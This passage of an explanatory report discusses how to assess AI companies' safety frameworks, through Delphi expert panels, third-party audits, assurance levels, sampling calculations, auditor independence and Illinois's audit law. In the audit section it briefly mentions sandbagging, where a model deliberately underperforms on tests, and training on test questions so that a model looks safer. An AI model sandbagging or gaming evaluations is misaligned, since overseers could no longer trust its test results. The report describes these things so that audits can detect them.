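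Whoever summarises the panel's reasons can strongly influence the result. A facilitator who gives three lines to the case for a high grade and one line to the case against can shift the panel without meaning to. Members can check for this if they receive the unedited comments along with the summary, with anything that identifies the writer removed.

### When to stop

An organiser can stop a Delphi study when the panel members agree (consensus) or when they stop changing their answers (stability). A panel can reach either one without the other. If four experts settle on an A and three on a D, and nobody has moved since the last round, the answers are stable but there is no consensus. Rowe and Wright favour stability, and consider it a mistake to run more rounds to try to force agreement when people have fundamental reasons for differing.

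A small example shows why agreement is a poor guide. Seven experts grade one criterion from A to F, and the organiser converts the grades to numbers, from 5 for an A to 0 for an F. The experts then see one another's reasons and grade again.

| | First survey | Second survey |
|---|---|---|
| Grades | 4, 4, 3, 2, 1, 1, 0 | 3, 3, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 |
| Mean | 2.14 | 2.14 |
| Standard deviation | 1.57 | 0.90 |
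| Median | 2 | 2 |
| Within one grade of the median | 4 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Exactly on the median | 1 of 7 | 2 of 7 |

The panel agrees much more than it did in the first round, but its estimate is still 2.14, a little above a D. Anyone who saw only the second survey would think that grade was more certain than it is. The second set of answers is not independent, because everyone had seen the first, so the standard error can't be calculated as in an ordinary survey, by dividing the standard deviation by the square root of seven. Doing so would wrongly show the standard error falling from 0.59 to 0.34. The report should therefore print the spread from both rounds.

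This panel has reached consensus if the organiser requires only that 90% of the grades lie within one grade of the median, but it falls well short if more than 60% must also be exactly on the median. The answers are not stable either. Four of the seven experts changed their grade between rounds, assuming the table lists them in the same order both times, and a third round might change the grades again.

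The organiser should write down a rule for when to stop before the first survey goes out. A reasonable rule might be to stop when fewer than 15% of the grades change between two rounds, or after the third round, whichever comes first. Without a rule, the organiser can keep running rounds until the holdouts get tired and give in, or stop as soon as the grade looks right to them.

Three rounds of a structured questionnaire are generally enough, according to Rowe and Wright. In one of the studies behind this advice, the quality of the estimates rose until the fourth round, and in another, accuracy rose until the third and then fell. Some participants also drop out with each extra round, which can distort the results. In the example, if the expert who gave the F had left after the first survey, the mean of the remaining first-round grades would have been 2.50 instead of 2.14, and the standard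 deviation 1.38 instead of 1.57. The framework would have seemed better and the panel more united, even though nobody had changed their mind. An organiser can detect this by recalculating the first-round results for only those who stayed to the end.

### Are Delphi panels more accurate?

RAND's own tests used questions with known answers. Dalkey recruited students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles, and gave them almanac questions whose answers they did not know but could sensibly estimate. In one test, ten graduate students answered 20 questions, half of the students in face-to-face discussion and half through four rounds of questionnaires. The questionnaire group was more accurate on 13 questions and the discussion group on 7. This difference was not statistically significant, since two equally good methods would produce a split at least that uneven about a quarter of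 the time by chance.

Dalkey also found that groups whose first answers were widely spread tended to have larger average errors. This gives some support to the intuition that agreement suggests accuracy, but only for first answers, which people give before they know what anyone else thinks. In the example above, the initial spread of 1.57 is thus a better guide to how wrong the panel might be than the later spread of 0.90.

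The fiercest criticism also came from RAND. In *Delphi Assessment* (1974), Harold Sackman examined about 150 Delphi studies and concluded that the method was unreliable and scientifically unvalidated. He urged companies and governments to drop it until experiments had shown that it worked. His main charge was that Delphi produces "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus". He argued that members take the median for the correct answer once they see it, and that those who still disagree by the third or fourth round give in to spare the group another round.

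He compared this with an experiment by the psychologist Muzafer Sherif, who had people sit in a dark room and look at a fixed point of light, which seems to drift in the dark. People judging alone gave different estimates of how far it moved, but after a few rounds of hearing one another's estimates, they settled on a common figure for the illusory movement.

Sackman also thought that panels answered too quickly and that the questions were too vague. He timed himself as a member of a Delphi panel for Bell Canada and answered 207 questions in 65 minutes, or 19 seconds each. Experts who read whole frameworks and justify their grades would take more care, although they would be more tempted to skim with each additional framework. The objection about vagueness is harder to answer. For the credibility criterion, Alaga and colleagues ask experts to judge how likely a framework is to keep risks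 acceptable if the company follows it. Panelists might agree on a grade but disagree about what "acceptable" means.

Sackman acknowledged that he had inferred much of his critique from the method's principles and from examples, and that he had suggested but not proved that most Delphi results were invalid. Fred Woudenberg reviewed the quantitative studies in *An Evaluation of Delphi* (1991) and found no evidence that the method was more accurate than other ways of using expert judgment. Like Sackman, he thought that panel members agreed mainly because the statistical feedback pressured them to conform.

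Rowe and Wright read the literature more favourably in their review *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999). In 12 of 16 studies, Delphi panels outperformed the simple average of people who had not interacted, with 2 losses and 2 ties. They outperformed ordinary discussion groups in 5 of 8 studies, with 1 loss and 2 ties. The review found no consistent advantage over other structured methods.

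The 12 studies that favoured Delphi are less impressive individually. Rowe and Wright report that only five of them found significant increases in accuracy over the rounds, and two of the five may have analysed the same data. The other seven gave qualified support, for example because Delphi did better more often than not, or only with real experts. In one of the two studies that went against Delphi, the panel ended up less accurate than its first-round average on seven of eight questions. In the other, it got worse on three of four.

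A Delphi study will probably improve modestly on a one-off survey if its members know the subject and exchange reasons as well as numbers. Many of the laboratory studies met neither condition, since they used students and sent them only averages, which may make the method look worse than it is. However, these experiments tested estimates of facts. None involved grading a policy from A to F, where there is no known correct answer to check the grade against.

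### Eminent members and the alternative of weighting

Anonymous rounds reduce the risk that panelists will defer to the most eminent member, because they don't know who gave which answer. Anonymity doesn't help against the pressure to conform to the majority, which panelists feel when they see the group's median. Organizers should therefore keep names out of the workshop to limit deference, and give reasons more prominence than averages to limit conformity.

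Another approach is to test the experts and give more weight to the better ones. In the best-known method, developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke, the organiser asks questions to which the organiser knows the answers but the experts do not. The experts give ranges instead of single figures. Someone who gives 90% ranges for 20 questions should capture the true answer about 18 times, and someone who captures it only eight times is badly overconfident. An expert could pass this test by giving very wide ranges, so the method also rewards narrow ones. An expert's weight in the final result depends on both scores. In a 2010 article in *Nature*, Willy Aspinall, a volcanologist who had used the method to advise on eruptions in Montserrat, recommended it to other fields.

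Weighting can change a grade considerably. Suppose three experts give a framework an E (1), a C (3) and a B (4). Their ordinary average is 2.67, which is nearer a C than a D. If their answers to the test questions earn them weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 respectively, the average falls to 1.90, just short of a D. The most eminent expert might receive the lowest weight, which is the method's attraction but also a reason eminent people may not want to take part.

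Good test questions are hard to find. Rowe and Wright recommend weighting everyone equally, because objective records of expertise exist mainly for repetitive tasks such as weather forecasting. Self-ratings are a poor substitute, since studies disagree about whether they predict accuracy at all. Short tests can also mislead. When Dalkey compared people's accuracy on the odd-numbered and even-numbered questions in sets of 20, the correlation was only about 0.4 to 0.6, which means that people did differ in ability but luck hid much of the difference.

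For safety frameworks, the most promising test questions are about what companies will do, such as whether a company will publish a model card on the day it releases its next model, or review its framework by the date it promised. The answers will be public a year later. Experts who predicted them well deserve more weight on compliance, the criterion for whether a company will keep its commitments. Good predictions do not necessarily justify more weight on credibility, because a good judge of how companies behave may know little about whether a safeguard would stop someone from building a biological weapon. Until experts have a record of such predictions, giving them all equal weight is easier to defend.

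### Delphi studies of AI

No published Delphi study appears to have graded AI companies' safety frameworks, although Alaga and colleagues suggested the idea in 2024. The Future of Life Institute's index assesses some of the same things, but it surveys its reviewers in a single round.

The closest large example, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), rates risks rather than companies. The study recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and ran three monthly online rounds from September to November 2025. The experts judged how severe 24 kinds of risk might be over the next five years, who was most vulnerable to them, and who was responsible for dealing with them. There was no workshop, but between rounds the experts received charts of everyone's answers, a summary of the written reasons, and the unedited reasons.

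If organisations carried on as they were, the panel estimated, 18 of the 24 risks each had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, defined as including more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The panel put the chance at 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities, or 12% if governments and companies took pragmatic precautions. The experts assigned developers of general-purpose AI high or primary responsibility for dealing with nearly all the risks. This strengthens the case for examining what those developers promise, but it does not show whether the promises are good enough.

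These probabilities may well be too high. Saeri and colleagues point out that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. Repeating the questions cannot correct a bias that most of the panel shares.

In the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, 214 of the 272 experts (79%) completed all three rounds. At that rate, an organiser who wants 15 experts at the end should start with 19. A Delphi study of safety frameworks might lose more, because each round requires more reading and, if the panel covers all twelve frameworks, another 84 grades from each expert. An organiser could reduce this work by asking again only about the grades on which experts disagreed widely in the first survey.

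To save their experts time, Saeri and colleagues filled in each person's earlier answers in the later rounds. This may have helped to keep people in the study, but it also made it easiest to leave an answer unchanged. Stable answers could therefore reflect a lack of time as much as a settled opinion. A framework study that stops once answers are stable should require members to confirm each contested grade and say briefly why they are keeping it.

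For the ratings of vulnerability and responsibility, Saeri and colleagues used a strict definition of consensus, which required at least 90% of answers to be within one point of the median and more than 60% to be exactly on it. The experts agreed mostly about extreme cases. Consensus was reached on 81% of the items with a median rating of "extremely vulnerable", compared with 14% of those rated "moderately vulnerable". If graders of frameworks behave the same way, they will agree on which companies deserve an F but disagree about the Cs and Ds, so those middling grades will most need further rounds.

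More rounds will not settle every disagreement. Saeri and colleagues distinguish disagreements about facts, such as who is exposed to a risk, from disagreements about values, such as who ought to bear responsibility for it. Better evidence could resolve the first kind but not the second. An expert may give a framework a low grade because its tests would miss a dangerous model, or because the expert tolerates less risk than the company. If researchers ask about the tests and risk tolerance separately, the panel can spend later rounds on the tests and just report how much risk each member would accept.

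## Carrying out an audit

An auditor can read the results of a company's safety tests, repeat some of the tests and find out whether anyone looked at the results before the model was released. Members of a Delphi panel can discuss whether the tests would catch a dangerous model, but they don't see the tests. For example, a company might promise to release no model until its safety committee has reviewed the dangerous-capability tests and approved the release. An auditor with access to the committee's minutes can check whether it met, which outsiders can't do.

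The auditor and the company first agree on the scope and the standard, then arrange secure access. The auditor gathers and weighs evidence, lets the company correct factual errors in a draft, and publishes a conclusion along with its limits.

### Adherence and effectiveness

Checking whether the committee approved each release is an audit of adherence to the company's own framework. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, call this a compliance review. They avoid the word "audit" because it usually implies a legal obligation, a more formal process and a higher level of assurance.

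An audit of effectiveness examines whether the committee's approval would keep risks acceptable. The auditor can't use the company's framework as the standard, because the framework is what they are judging. If it defines acceptable risk as whatever the committee approves, an auditor using that definition will pass every model the committee approves. The definition has to come from outside the framework, such as from a law, an international standard or the rubric that Alaga and colleagues offer as an audit standard.

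Auditors have few outside standards to choose from. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal by researchers from more than 20 organisations, says that no audit criteria for advanced AI are yet both detailed enough and accepted by everyone. One suggestion is that governments set a level of risk that companies must stay below and leave private bodies to work out how. Until governments set such a level, an auditor of effectiveness has to pick a standard and defend it, and readers who would tolerate less risk can reasonably reject the result. Adherence is less contentious, since a company's critics and supporters can agree on facts such as whether its committee met on a given date.

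Auditors should report the two findings separately. Otherwise, a company that has followed a weak framework can announce that it "passed a safety audit", and many people will assume that its models are safe.

### Agreeing on scope and standard

An audit can be right about everything it covers and still give the wrong impression of the company, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. An auditor may find that a company controls its best-known chatbot well but miss an internal research model with far broader permissions. The public product may have excellent filters while the company stores its model weights carelessly, so that a thief who steals the weights can use the model without them. A model that refuses dangerous requests in a chat may also cause harm once other software lets it carry out a long series of actions.

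For these reasons, they want auditors to look at the company as a whole, including its models, computing hardware and how it makes decisions. To spend less, a company can limit the audit to one product, but the contract and the final report should state this limit clearly. The contract should also let auditors widen their enquiries if they find something worrying.

Next, someone has to turn the framework's commitments into things an auditor can check. The easiest way is to grade each commitment as written. Outsiders will find this easy to follow, but it leaves a lot to interpretation. Alternatively, the company can break each commitment into controls, which are specific policies, procedures or technical measures. In an example from Homewood and colleagues, the objective is to keep a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) accurate after release. The controls include naming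 two people to monitor it, reviewing the threats every quarter and holding a meeting after each release. The auditor then tests a random set of controls and records whether each is in place.

For the promise about the safety committee, one control might be that members receive the test results at least two days before they vote. Another might be that engineers can't release a model until the system contains a record of the committee's approval.

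Under this approach, the company or a firm it hires writes the controls before the audit, and may weaken a demanding commitment in doing so. For example, a control that requires only "a committee meeting before release" would be satisfied even if the committee saw no results. Before testing the controls, the auditor should therefore check that together they cover the whole original commitment.

A third option is to rate how well developed each process is on a five-level scale. A company that promised to forecast when models will become dangerous would be at level 1 if it made almost no forecasts, and at level 3 if it made them consistently and managers used them in their decisions. Homewood and colleagues think this usually goes beyond a compliance review, because the company has to define several levels even though only one of them marks compliance.

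Some commitments are impossible to test. For example, Anthropic's 2025 policy said the company "may also solicit external expert input" before certain decisions, which is true whether or not it consults anyone. An auditor should list such a commitment as untestable rather than kept, and can recommend replacing it with a rule about when the company must consult experts.

### Choosing the auditor

Homewood and colleagues rated six types of firm on five qualities. The ratings are their own judgments, but they are a useful guide to what each type of firm lacks.

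| Type of firm | Knowledge of advanced AI | Risk management | Compliance reviews | Public reputation | Handling sensitive information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Four accountants (Deloitte, EY, KPMG, PwC) | Low | High | High | High | High |
| AI evaluators, such as METR | High | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Management consultants | Low | High | Low | Medium | High |
| AI audit firms | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
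| Security auditors | Low | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Law firms | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |

Accounting firms have the skills an audit needs except an understanding of advanced AI, which is the main strength of AI evaluation firms. Homewood and colleagues therefore suggest that an accounting firm lead the audit and hire an evaluation firm as a subcontractor. The choice of auditor also depends on who pays it.

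When specialists divide the work, they may leave something unchecked. For example, the accountants might confirm that the safety committee met, and the evaluators that the tests were sound, without anyone checking that the committee saw those tests. Brundage and colleagues want one lead auditor to take responsibility for the whole audit, including the parts that other firms carry out.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

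Two audits can reach the same conclusion but deserve very different amounts of trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this difference clear. The levels describe how confident an auditor can be, not how safe the company is, so an auditor working at a high AAL could conclude that a company's safeguards are very poor. The costs in the table are rough estimates, and the last column gives the group's view in January 2026.

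| Level | Time and cost | Access | What the auditor takes on trust | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Several versions of one system through a programming interface, with filters on or off; some internal documents and interviews | Most of what the company states | Feasible already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Partial view of the inner workings of key systems; samples of logs; decision records; staff from several departments | That the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
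| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Everything, including model weights and training data; continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Uncertain, perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | As AAL-3, plus tamper-evident records, short-notice inspections and several separate audit teams | That nobody has an unknown way to evade the checks or break well-studied encryption | Uncertain, perhaps late 2027 |

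At AAL-1, an auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. This is a modest claim, because more skilled testers might have drawn out abilities that the auditor missed. It also applies to only one system and reveals little about the rest of the company.

At AAL-2, an auditor could report that they reproduced the company's capability tests and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure for a particular model. This is the lowest level that is much use for judging whether a company follows its framework. An AAL-1 auditor may notice that a document contradicts the framework, but cannot tell whether staff do what the documents describe.

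An AAL-3 auditor could conclude that the company has carried out no secret training above an agreed size. That conclusion requires compute accounting, which tracks how the company uses its chips so that a large hidden project would show up as unexplained computing time. AAL-4 uses methods from arms control and is meant to be reliable even if a rich and determined company tries to cheat. Inspectors would arrive unannounced and take apart samples of hardware to look for tampering. Brundage and colleagues think governments might need such audits to verify a safety agreement between the United States and China.

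They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all developers of advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They count METR's review of an Anthropic risk report among the first audits at AAL-1. Their dates for the other levels are forecasts that depend on investment, and reaching AAL-2 also requires standard methods and better protection for trade secrets. The practice was still at an early stage when Brundage wrote, in *The Launch of AVERI*, that his organisation, which promotes such audits, planned pilot projects to take the field "from 0 to 1".

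### Getting access without leaking secrets

Companies have good reason to be careful about what they show an auditor. Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without its safeguards, and an auditor's notes on a company's security would help a thief get in. A study that Homewood and colleagues cite counted 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. The count covers third parties in general, so it doesn't show how often auditors cause leaks.

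Other industries have ways to reduce the danger. Auditors can work in a reading room at the company's offices or on laptops the company monitors, and the company can log every file they open. It can also split sensitive material among several auditors so that none sees everything. In mergers, "clean teams" read confidential documents but take no part in decisions where the knowledge would give them a conflict of interest. Non-disclosure agreements add legal penalties.

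Auditors also need to keep their test questions secret. If the company sees them, it can train its model to answer them safely, making the model look safer than it is. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on these questions without permission. Auditors can also plant distinctive "canary" data in the tests to help detect later whether a model was trained on them.

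Technology may eventually let an auditor test a developer's model without either side seeing the other's secrets. The organisation OpenMined has tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, using software that runs the tests inside a secure part of a chip. So far it has worked only on small models that the public doesn't use.

Companies will still refuse some requests for access. If a company has a good reason, the auditor should describe the gap in the report. If it doesn't, Brundage and colleagues advise drawing an adverse inference, as financial auditing standards allow. For example, if a company refuses without good reason to share its committee's minutes, the auditor should not give it the benefit of the doubt about what they contain.

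### Gathering evidence

Homewood and colleagues divide the evidence into four tiers. The auditor checking the committee promise could use all four and might reach a different conclusion after each.

Structural evidence covers how the company intends to govern itself, and includes organisation charts, board minutes and signed statements from management. The auditor learns from these that a committee exists and has the power to block a release. Procedural evidence covers how the company carries out its policies. An approval email might confirm that the committee voted to release a particular model on 14 May.

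The auditor then gathers operational evidence from interviews, meetings and walkthroughs (following a piece of work from start to finish). A committee member might mention in an interview that the test results arrived an hour before the vote. Finally, the auditor gathers technical evidence from the company's models and computer systems. The system logs might show that the model went live on 13 May, the day before the committee approved it, a problem that an audit limited to the first two tiers would have missed.

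Interviews are valuable because staff sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have never raised with senior management. But employees may keep quiet because they fear retaliation, worry about breaking a confidentiality agreement, own shares that would lose value, or doubt that speaking up will change anything. Another deterrent is that a record showing staff knew about a danger and did nothing could help someone sue the company for negligence.

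The auditor can make it easier for employees to talk by holding private interviews, running an anonymous survey and having the company explain in writing what its confidentiality agreements allow. It also helps if the auditor chooses whom to interview, because managers may leave out the people with the most to complain about.

Watching a safety test shows that the company can run it properly, but staff may take more care while someone is watching. At AAL-2, auditors therefore repeat a sample of past tests and compare the results with those the company reported. They also test models with the safeguards off to see the worst that could happen if the safeguards failed. They look for signs of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, and check that the model they are testing is the one the public uses.

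### How many records to check

Auditors rarely have time to examine everything, so they check a sample. Suppose a company made 20 release decisions last year and breached its safety framework in two of them. An auditor picks five of the decisions at random and checks them for breaches.

The chance that the first record is clean is 18 in 20. If it is, 17 of the remaining 19 are clean, and so on. The chance that all five are clean is

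18/20 × 17/19 × 16/18 × 15/17 × 14/16 = 0.55.

The auditor will therefore miss both breaches 55% of the time. For a sample of *n* records, the chance of missing both is (20 − *n*)(19 − *n*)/380, which gives the following results.

| Records checked | Chance of missing both breaches | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55.3% | 44.7% |
| 10 | 23.7% | 76.3% |
| 15 | 5.3% | 94.7% |
| 16 | 3.2% | 96.8% |

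An auditor who wants at least a 95% chance of finding a breach must check 16 of the 20 records, so it makes sense to check all 20. Sampling saves much more work when there are many records. If the company had taken 200 decisions and broken its framework in 20 of them, the same proportion, a random sample of 27 would be enough.

Finding no breaches in a small sample is weak evidence that there were none overall. If eight of the 20 decisions had been breaches, a random sample of five would miss them all just over 5% of the time. An auditor who finds no breaches in five records can therefore rule out nine or more breaches with 95% confidence, but not eight.

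These figures hold only if the auditor recognises every breach in the sampled records. If the auditor spots only 80% of the breaches in those records, the chance of finding at least one in a sample of 16 falls from 97% to 88%. A larger sample helps only a little, because even an auditor who checked all 20 records would miss both breaches 4% of the time. Better evidence about each decision may help more than a few extra records.

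The calculation also depends on the auditor choosing the records at random. If the company picks them, it can hand over 16 of the 18 clean ones, and the chance of finding a breach is zero. Even an honest employee trying to help by gathering the best-documented decisions will tend to leave out the rushed ones, where breaches are more likely.

Random selection can't catch a breach that is missing from the company's list of decisions. For example, an engineer might have given a customer early access to a model without anyone thinking of it as a release, so nobody asked the committee or recorded it. If both breaches happened this way, the list contains 18 decisions, and an auditor could check them all and find nothing wrong. If only one breach is missing, a random sample of 16 from the 19 listed decisions has an 84% chance of including the other.

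The auditor needs to build a list of releases from sources other than the committee's files, such as public announcements, customer contracts and server logs that record when each model went live. Any release without a matching committee decision is a possible breach. Brundage and colleagues also suggest protected channels for whistleblowers and rewards for people who report that a company has left something out.

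They call this the completeness problem and consider it one of the main obstacles to AAL-3 and AAL-4. Some of the most dangerous actions, such as switching off a safety feature or carrying a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick, leave few traces. Compute accounting can help to reveal a large secret training run, but it wouldn't detect the removal of weights on a USB stick.

### Weighing the findings and hearing the company

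After gathering the evidence, the auditor decides whether the company kept, partly kept or broke each commitment, or whether there is too little evidence to tell. Without the last category, an auditor might count a missing record as a pass. The auditor should write down what counts as a breach before looking at the records, because it is tempting to relax the criteria for a company that has been friendly and helpful.

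Breaches also differ in seriousness. Forgetting to sign the minutes of a meeting that clearly took place is a lapse in record-keeping. Releasing a model before anyone has read the test results defeats the purpose of the commitment, even if the results turn out to be reassuring. A count of breaches would treat these as equal, so the auditor should describe each one and explain its likely effect on risk.

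The company then sees a draft. It can correct factual errors, supply evidence the auditor missed and respond to the preliminary conclusions. If the draft gives the approval date as 14 May, for example, the company might produce an email showing that the committee voted on 12 May, before the model went live. The company can also argue that a breach was minor, but the auditor decides whether it was. Brundage and colleagues want the company's objections recorded with the auditor's replies, and they propose arbitration for disputes that would otherwise delay the report.

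Companies often fix problems before the report comes out, which is one of the benefits of an audit. The report should still include both the breach and the fix. Otherwise, a company that broke its commitments all year and fixed the problems in the last week would look the same as one that had kept them.

### Stating and publishing the conclusion

A good conclusion makes clear what the auditor checked and what remains uncertain. For the 20 release decisions, it might read: "We randomly chose 16 of the 20 decisions on the company's list. The committee had approved all 16 before release. We did not confirm that the list was complete." An auditor who wrote only "The company complies with its framework" would be claiming much more than they know.

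Brundage and colleagues want every report to give its scope, assurance level, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. It should also list anything the auditor left out and say whether the reason was lack of time, lack of relevance or refused access. Another auditor with the same access should be able to repeat the main steps.

The company usually decides how much of this to publish. Homewood and colleagues describe four choices: publish nothing, announce that a review took place, publish a summary, or publish a detailed report with plans for fixing the problems. Secrecy may make staff more candid and protects sensitive information, but it doesn't help outsiders find out whether the company kept its word. A bare announcement isn't much more informative, and it may impress people who assume the result was good.

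Brundage and colleagues propose that the full report go to the board, senior executives and, in some cases, regulators. The public would get a summary, with a statement from the auditor that it is fair. This is a sensible compromise because it protects the company's secrets without letting the company quietly omit the worst findings.

Homewood and colleagues also describe a "minimalist" review for companies that are new to the process. An accounting firm would read only structural documents and grade the commitments as written, and the company could announce the review without disclosing the result. They think leading companies could do at least this much in a first review. It might be useful practice, but they acknowledge that structural documents give limited assurance of actual compliance. Outsiders should therefore infer little from such a review beyond the company's willingness to be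 reviewed.

The company should also decide in advance how it will respond to a bad result. Otherwise, the people who want to release the model will have a strong incentive to argue that the breaches were minor. The company could commit to delaying certain releases until it has fixed breaches in a few key areas, or in all areas. Delays give it a strong reason to fix problems, but also a reason to patch them hastily.

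### When findings expire

Audit findings about how safe a system is can go out of date within days, whereas a finding about a past event, such as a company's committee approving a model on 12 May, stays true. The company might give the model a new tool, relax a filter or send some users' requests to a different model, and any of these changes could make the system more dangerous even if the model's weights stayed the same.

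Brundage and colleagues want each finding to list the conditions it depends on, such as the version of the model, its safety settings and who can use it. If any condition changes materially, the finding should lapse or drop to a lower status until someone has reviewed it. Similarly, an aviation organisation that changes so much that it no longer meets the requirements must apply to amend its certificate. Such a rule is harder to apply to AI because companies update their systems often and nobody has settled how big a change must be to count. The auditor and the company should agree on a list of changes that count before the audit ends, and the company should report them as they happen.

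Some findings also need checking more often than others. Brundage and colleagues suggest examining a company's governance and safety culture once or twice a year, with extra reviews after major training runs, releases and serious incidents. Automated monitoring would cover things that can change at any moment, such as how a model responds to users.

Homewood and colleagues recommend a review every 12 months for companies that want more than the minimum. A fixed date gives outsiders some confidence that reviews will continue, but staff may follow the rules more carefully as the date approaches. This habit is useful if reviews are tied to releases, because staff will then be most careful when a new model is about to reach the public. However, such reviews could delay the release, so companies are likely to resist them.

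## Auditor independence and audit requirements

An auditor who finds a breach has to decide how serious to call it, and the company that committed the breach may be paying the auditor. If a company released a model the day before its safety committee approved it, the auditor could call this a breach of the framework or a scheduling error without saying anything false. If the contract covered only whether the committee had met, the auditor could also leave the early release out of the report.

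### How a company can influence its auditor

The most obvious pressure on an auditor's independence is being paid by the company it audits. Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $200,000 a year from one AI company and expects to keep it as a client for another five years. If an honest but harsh report raises the chance of losing the client by 40 percentage points, it costs the auditor 0.4 × $1 million = $400,000 in expected profit. This pressure exists even if nobody offers a bribe or mentions the next contract. The auditor would also struggle to replace the client, because few companies develop advanced AI.

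An auditor who takes no payment from a company still depends on it for access. METR takes no payment from the companies it assesses, but in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report on an incident at OpenAI, the investigators acknowledge that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They say this worry affected their judgment calls in drafting, editing and agreeing redactions, although they stand by their substantive claims. Few auditors disclose such pressure, but others who depend on a company's goodwill probably feel it too.

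A company that chooses its own auditor can look for one who is lenient or who will accept restrictive terms. It can also keep an honest auditor from finding problems by narrowing the audit's scope or deciding which records and employees the auditor sees. Outsiders may not learn of this because, as Brundage and colleagues note, companies usually negotiate a separate contract for each assessment and the public rarely sees the terms.

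Finally, the company may control publication. Reuters reported in October 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The companies feared that findings would leak trade secrets, which is reasonable because the details of how a company trains its models may be both its most valuable secret and the best evidence of how dangerous the models are. But a company could also make this argument just to hide an embarrassing result.

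### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Some of the best evidence that these arrangements matter comes from a two-year field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid the private auditors who reported on their pollution. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues changed the market for audits so that auditors had an incentive to report accurately, and compared the results with those of the existing system.

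Under the existing system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although true emissions were typically higher. This pattern is more suspicious than a high pass rate. If most plants had complied, many readings would probably have been well below the limit and some close to it. An auditor who adjusts a bad reading, however, only needs to get it under the limit.

The new incentives made auditors more truthful and greatly reduced the share of plants they falsely reported as compliant. Plants in the reformed system then cut their pollution. This suggests that auditors' independence can affect both the accuracy of audit reports and how much harm companies do.

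Bias could be harder to correct in AI audits than in these pollution audits. A second inspector can measure a chimney's emissions and compare the result with a numerical limit. If an auditor calls a company's oversight "adequate", a second auditor may honestly disagree, which makes it difficult to prove that the first was lenient. The plants also had to meet pollution standards set by regulators, whereas an AI company that volunteers for an audit may face no penalty for a bad result. The experiment is strong evidence that auditors respond to incentives, but weaker evidence about how much any one reform would improve AI audits.

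### Remedies and their costs

Companies could instead pay into a common fund that pays the auditors. This would remove the expected loss of $400,000 in the example, but only if the company also had no say in who audited it the following year. Someone would have to run the fund and set the fees. Fees that were too low would lead to shallow audits, and fixed fees would give auditors little financial reason to do more than the minimum. Brundage and colleagues want researchers to urgently explore alternatives to payment by the audited company. One alternative is charitable funding, though an auditor might then hesitate to publish findings that its donors would dislike.

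Another option is to let a regulator or a lottery assign the auditor. The company then couldn't reward a lenient auditor with repeat business or punish a strict one. But it would have to show its secrets to people it hadn't chosen, who might know little about its systems. Assignment also works poorly when there are few candidates. If only three firms are competent to audit a company and two of them already do other work for it, only one independent firm is left to assign.

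Cooling-off periods address the conflict of interest that arises when auditors used to work for the company or hope to work there later. Brundage and colleagues want these periods for moves in both directions. They also want mandatory disclosure of financial ties, and standard contract terms so that companies can't shop around for a favourable deal. But former employees often know best where to look for problems, and AI changes so fast that a two-year wait could make much of their knowledge out of date. Briefly barring people from auditing a former employer, while letting them audit its competitors, would lose less expertise.

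Accreditation would help customers and governments identify competent auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose a version with several tiers and endorsements for specialities. Their scheme could keep out inexperienced firms, but it could also protect established ones from competition or reward auditors for completing checklists. Staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which all assess AI companies, co-wrote the proposal. They know the work well, but their employers could benefit from rules that create demand for it.

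The proposal also includes a non-profit body to oversee auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of American public companies. The body's standards would need government approval, and it could revoke bad auditors' accreditation. Suppose that losing accreditation would cost the auditor in the example $5 million. Softening the report to save $400,000 would then pay only if the chance of losing accreditation were below 8%. If the body re-examined one audit in five and recognised half of the softened reports it saw, the chance would be 10%, just enough to deter the auditor.

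That calculation depends on the oversight body being willing to carry out its threat. If there were only three or four accredited auditors, removing one might leave companies unable to get an audit, and the auditors would know this. The body would also need access to much of the same confidential evidence, adding another possible source of leaks. The body would be most useful once there were enough auditors for it to dismiss a bad one, which is a reason to train more auditors early.

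### The audit law in Illinois

Of the three American states with laws on advanced AI, only Illinois requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The law firm Cooley (2026) sees the audit requirement as a possible shift from disclosure to outside verification, and compares it with the one in the European Union's Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms.

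The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers to file a disclosure statement with the state from January 2027. From 1 January 2028, they must publish and follow a safety framework and hire a third party each year to audit their compliance. A company that qualifies as a large developer after that date has 90 days before the audit requirement applies.

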